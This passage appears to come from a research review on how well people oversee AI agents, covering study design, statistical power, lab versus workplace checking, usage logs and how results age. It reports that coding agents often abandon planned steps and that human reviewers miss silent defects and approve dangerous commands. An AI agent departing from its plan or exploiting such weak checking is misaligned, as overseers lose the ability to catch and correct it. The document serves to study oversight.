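| Training time | Designers explain their own interface at greater length | Let people practise with each until they pass the same short test |
| Visual polish | People prefer the display that looks finished | Use the same fonts, colours and spacing |

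The error rate is the hardest thing to match when the planners differ. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) combines a task-network planner with ChatGPT and proves that any plan the system generates achieves the given tasks. The proof covers only the plan, so an agent could still fail if its description of the website were wrong. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that fairly small language models with symbolic planning outperformed larger models that chose their actions directly.

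An agent's higher accuracy can be mistaken for better oversight. Suppose one agent makes an error in 30% of tasks and another in 10%, and users correct half of each agent's errors. Then 85% of the first agent's tasks end correctly, compared with 95% of the second's. Users oversee both agents equally well, so the whole difference comes from the agents' error rates.

Seeding the same errors solves this problem but removes a real benefit of the better planner. A study can report both the correction rate on identical errors and the overall success rate when each agent makes its own mistakes. The seeded errors should be ones that either agent could make. For example, a symbolic planner that checks whether an order has shipped won't try to cancel a shipped one, but it can still choose the wrong order when two are open.

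Speed raises the same conflict. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) reports that a hybrid planner called ChatGPT less often, and solved at least as many problems, when it stored general versions of ChatGPT's suggestions. An agent like this might become faster with use. Playing both agents at the same pace is right for testing a display, but it hides differences in speed, so it can't show which agent saves more time.

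Sometimes a new interface is meant to help by showing additional information. If the designer claims that showing preconditions helps users, the plain trace used for comparison has to leave them out. If the claim is that a tree is easier to read than a list, both the tree and the list have to include them.

### Recorded runs and live agents

Researchers can match most of these conditions by showing everyone a frozen trace, a recording of a finished run. Participants then see the same errors at the same moments, and the researchers can score every verdict. The dark-patterns study used video recordings of Operator to avoid long waits and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, let it continue if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the task if they objected.

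This set-up can show whether people notice a problem and reject the agent's work, but not whether Operator would have followed a correction, because a recording doesn't respond to what people do. People also lose less by skipping a video than by abandoning a half-finished order, so they may object more readily than they would at home.

A live agent lets researchers measure effective control, but it also makes the results depend more on chance. Suppose 12 people each do two tasks with each interface, and the agent makes an error in 30% of runs. On average, about seven of the 24 runs with each interface would contain an error, but anything from three to eleven would be unsurprising. Participants might face twice as many errors with one interface as with the other, and those errors might also be harder to deal with. Live websites add more variation when prices or pages change between sessions.

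One compromise is to play the same recorded run up to a seeded error and then let the live agent continue from a saved copy of the shop. Every participant then faces the same error, and the agent can respond to whatever they tell it. This works for studying corrections during or after a run, but not changes to the plan, because a user who edits the plan at the start may prevent the error or cause a different one.

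To test HierarchiCraft fully, researchers would need to use a live agent from the planning stage onwards and run several related tasks in a row to see whether the corrections HierarchiCraft stores still help in later tasks. They would also need to give the baseline agent the same corrections and later tasks.

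## How far do results from small laboratory studies carry?

Even a comparison with the right baseline can be too small to answer its question. Zhao and colleagues compared two interfaces with eight people, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did so with twelve. When everyone uses both interfaces, researchers can express the size of the effect as

standardised difference = average change per person / standard deviation of those changes.

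Suppose people check a cancellation 10 seconds faster on average with a new trace, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 50 seconds. The standardised difference is then 0.2. This equals Cohen's *d* if people's times with the two interfaces correlate at 0.5, and is larger than *d* if the correlation is stronger.

### What twelve people can detect

The power of a study is its chance of getting a significant result if there really is a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. These figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level:

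| True standardised difference | Power with 12 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 199 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 34 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 12 |

A study of 12 people will usually miss a small or medium difference. In the final Magentic-UI study, each person gave only four verdicts per interface. If each verdict had a 75% chance of being right, the difference in a person's accuracy between interfaces would have a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points from chance alone. The study could then reliably detect only gains of about 27 points or more. Accuracy with the ordinary trace was 73%, so a gain that large would have required a perfect score. This is partly why Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes with intervals instead of significance tests.

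Such a study can find no significant difference between two interfaces even when they do differ. To claim that the interfaces are equally good, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies between minus and plus that amount. If that difference is 0.2 and the interfaces really are equal, the study needs about 215 people for an 80% chance of showing this with the usual 90% interval.

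Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 12 people, the measured difference has to reach 0.64 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result overstates it at least threefold, and roughly one in twenty points in the wrong direction. Readers mostly hear about striking results, and the difference tends to shrink when someone repeats the study. Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller placebo effect with 762 people than earlier work suggested, although their study also differed in design. The largest effect in the Magentic-UI study was the rise in confidence when people missed an error. A repeat will probably find a smaller rise, even apart from the problem of comparing only missed errors.

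### Repeated verdicts, tasks and rounds

Twelve people who give eight verdicts each produce 96 verdicts, but a careful person will tend to be right several times and a careless one wrong several times. For an average such as the share of errors caught, the verdicts are worth about

number of verdicts / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones, where *m* is the number of verdicts per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 96 verdicts are worth 40. Steady differences between people matter less when each person is compared with themselves, because they cancel out.

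The same problem affects large datasets. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far coding agents departed from their plans in 2,646 sessions, but the sessions came from only 205 code repositories, and *ρ* for repositories was 0.155. By the same formula, the sessions were statistically equivalent to at most about 930 independent ones. They allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by repository.

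Tasks vary as well as people, as the 8% to 75% spread in repair rates showed. A mixed-effects model can take both into account:

log-odds of a right verdict = *a* + *b* × (new interface) + *person* + *task*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. "New interface" is 1 or 0, *b* is its effect, and the last two terms allow for some people being more careful and some tasks being easier. A fuller version also lets the interface's effect differ between people and between tasks. Such a model needs enough people and tasks to estimate how much each varies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried mixed-effects models and found that they often failed to converge.

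Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having few tasks. Suppose an interface's benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With eight tasks, the average benefit has a standard error of about 7 points even if a thousand people take part. With 32 tasks, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Each person can still do only eight tasks if researchers vary which eight they assign.

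Learning between rounds is harder to remove. Counterbalancing evens out general practice, but it can't correct for a lesson that only one interface teaches. Someone who starts with a checklist of requirements may keep checking requirements after switching to the plain trace, which raises the plain-trace score and makes the checklist look less useful than it is. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing people who used the interfaces in different orders. They can also analyse the first round alone, but then they are comparing different people. With 12 people per group, that comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 394 people per group.

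Measuring many outcomes makes chance findings more likely, as with the nine intervals in the Magentic-UI study. The best remedy is to name one main outcome in a public registry before collecting data, along with the sample size and the rules for excluding participants. For a study of oversight, that outcome might be sensitivity, *d′*. Researchers can treat the other outcomes as exploratory or apply Holm's correction, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. With six outcomes, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one misses its threshold.

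Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also set a pass mark before checking how well a language model extracted plans from the agents' text. The model needed 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it scored 0.81. Setting the mark beforehand kept them from choosing one that the model had already passed.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A large, well-analysed study can still give the wrong detection rate for everyday work, because laboratory conditions affect how people check.

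| Laboratory condition | Probable effect on the share of errors caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People have been told to check | Raises it | At home they might not look at all |
| Short tasks | Raises it | There is less to read and less time to get tired |
| Errors that the researchers know about, often in half of the runs | Raises it | People meet errors often, and the cases are clear enough to score |
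| Technology-company staff | Raises it compared with the public; unknown compared with specialists in their own field | They know how agents fail but may not know the subject |
| Someone else's goal | Lowers it | The shopper knows which flat is hers, but a participant has to remember it |
| No personal stakes | Unknown | A missed error costs nothing, but no other work competes for attention |
| One session | Unknown | The interface is unfamiliar, but habits have had little time to form |

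These influences probably lead studies to overstate detection, though nobody has measured all of them together. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much instructions may matter. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were studying their approvals. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. By comparison, participants in the final Magentic-UI study, whose only job was to check, rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers.

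These studies differ in much more than their instructions. A permission prompt takes seconds to approve, while the Magentic-UI participants had about five minutes per answer. The testers weren't working on their own code, so some may have approved a command they would have refused in their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support its case for automatic checking. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to show everyone the same runs and tell only half of them to look for errors.

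The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A laboratory study with eight runs is too short to show such a decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest.

The short tasks in laboratory studies may resemble much real use of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of the turns in Claude Code (stretches in which the agent works without stopping) lasted less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Laboratory studies provide the least evidence about these long runs, in which an agent has the most time to go wrong unnoticed.

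### What people do at work

Interviews and fieldwork show which kinds of checking laboratory studies leave out. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Most laboratory studies of traces test only the review, so they don't capture the errors people prevent by writing instructions or splitting a job into small pieces.

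Many developers used shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. They judged the work by its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary. One gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. These shortcuts can fail. Agents often abandon planned steps, the silent defects in the Python study passed the automatic checks, and two agents can make the same mistake.

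The developers also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". A single detection rate for developers would average over these two kinds of work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that people can't review in full.

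The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the authors did. Most participants had generous budgets and gave agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched an agent at work. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the four forms of oversight in the paper partly follow the order of the questions.

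Passi and Singh observed specialists at work in a computational biology laboratory and published their account in July 2026. It isn't fully independent of the interview study, because Samir Passi co-wrote both. In one task, an agent had to decide from video data when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. Someone who didn't know this might have learned nothing from the plot.

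The plot couldn't reveal every error, however. Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, starts at one. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label is off by one video frame, but the code still runs and the plot still shows the legs alternating. An outsider designing seeded errors for a study might not think of this one, and technology-company staff would probably miss it more often than the biologists.

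Unlike ordinary users, these biologists and computer scientists were testing the agents. They expected failures and examined outputs, logs and traces after each run. Their work shows what careful experts can find when their job is to look for errors, but a scientist with a deadline might look only at the final number.

### What usage logs record

Usage logs cover far more people than any fieldwork, and researchers don't have to set up a task. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its own products. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

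Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company also gives other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users who never changed the settings would appear to prefer approving each step. People who gave up after 20 sessions are also missing from the experienced group, so some of the change may reflect who kept using the tool.

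People also interrupt agents for different reasons, so a rise in interruptions can include many that have nothing to do with noticing an error. Claude itself classified the interruptions and attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to people having received enough help to continue on their own.

Approvals are just as ambiguous, because logs rarely show whether an approval was right. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may examine plans more closely, but a plan is also more likely to need changing than a routine command.

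The same gap can exist in sessions recorded as successes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It counts a session as a verified success if a language model judges that the user reached the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. A session from the Python study in which the programmer missed a silent defect could meet this standard, because the tests passed and the programmer was satisfied. Anthropic states that it can't observe what happened to the code afterwards.

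Researchers can estimate a detection rate from logs if experts audit a sample of the decisions. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 actions and reject 300. Experts examine all the rejections and find that 60 were justified. They also examine 500 randomly chosen approvals and find that ten (2%) were wrong, which suggests about 194 wrong approvals in total. Users therefore caught 60 of about 254 bad actions, or 24%. The sample of approvals is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 36%.

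Such an audit requires experts to see users' work. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the data behind its February study by hand, so an audit would need users who had agreed to it. The experts would also need to know what each user had wanted, which the log may not contain.

### How results age

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs by GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Better agents make fewer errors, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Here are two invented agents, each with 100 runs:

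| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors, of which people catch 90% | 20 | 2 |
| Subtle errors, of which people catch 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Share of all errors caught | 67% | 34% |
| Errors missed per 100 runs | 10 | 6.6 |

The overall detection rate halves, even though people spot each kind of error as often as before and fewer errors get through. A study that reports detection rates separately for each kind of error will therefore stay useful for longer than one that reports only the overall rate.

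Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because they encourage complacency, but they don't measure this. Newer agents could also make some errors easier to find. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks which order to cancel gives the shopper a chance to stop it from canceling the wrong one.

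Products and the ways people use them change along with the models. Anthropic's February figures predate the switch to automatic checking in August 2026. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% in the seven months to April 2026, so a study built around debugging would have become less typical of actual use.

Findings about how people check an agent's work may last longer. More than 40 years ago, Bainbridge described how hard it is for people to monitor an automated system, and that difficulty doesn't depend on a particular model. In the Magentic-UI studies, people accepted wrong answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 because the process looked reasonable. They gave this reason less often in the GPT-5 study, but the interface had also changed, so it isn't clear whether the newer model contributed to the drop.

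### Rerunning a study on newer agents

Researchers can find out what has changed by repeating the same protocol. They keep the instructions, interface, questions and recruitment rules, and save the original agent's runs. In the repeat, they randomly assign some participants to the old runs and others to a newer agent's runs on the same tasks. Suppose these are the shares of errors caught:

| | First study | Repeat two years later |
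|---|---|---|
| Original agent's runs | 54% | 46% |
| Newer agent's runs | – | 30% |

The share of errors people caught was 24 points lower with the newer agent than in the original study, but only 16 of those points come from the change of agent. The share also fell by 8 points for the old runs, perhaps because people had grown used to trusting agents. Comparing only the original result with the newer agent's would therefore overstate the effect of the change. To detect a 16-point difference, each group in the repeat would have to judge about 143 errors, or more if each person judged several.

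Adding the same seeded errors to both sets of runs would help explain the 16-point difference. If people catch the seeded errors equally often in both sets, the newer agent's own errors are probably subtler. If they catch fewer in the newer agent's runs, something about its trace, such as more persuasive explanations, may be making errors harder to notice.

The biology laboratory already works partly in this way. Its researchers build tasks and scoring rules that they can rerun with different agents, versions and prompts. They use the runs to test agents, but could also give them to human reviewers. They also found that the prompt affects what the test measures. When a long prompt spells out the method, the agent has less to work out for itself than with a short prompt, which requires it to make more assumptions. A rerun should therefore include both kinds of prompt. Each should be run several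 times, because one success shows only that the agent can sometimes do the task.

Natural errors take more work to collect from newer agents, which fail less often. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, researchers need about 480 runs to get 24 errors. The agent can work unattended, but someone has to score every run. Websites also change, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to update some of the answers in the public task collection they used. Saved copies of the sites would keep the answers fixed. Researchers should also keep some tasks unpublished, since developers may train later models on the published ones.
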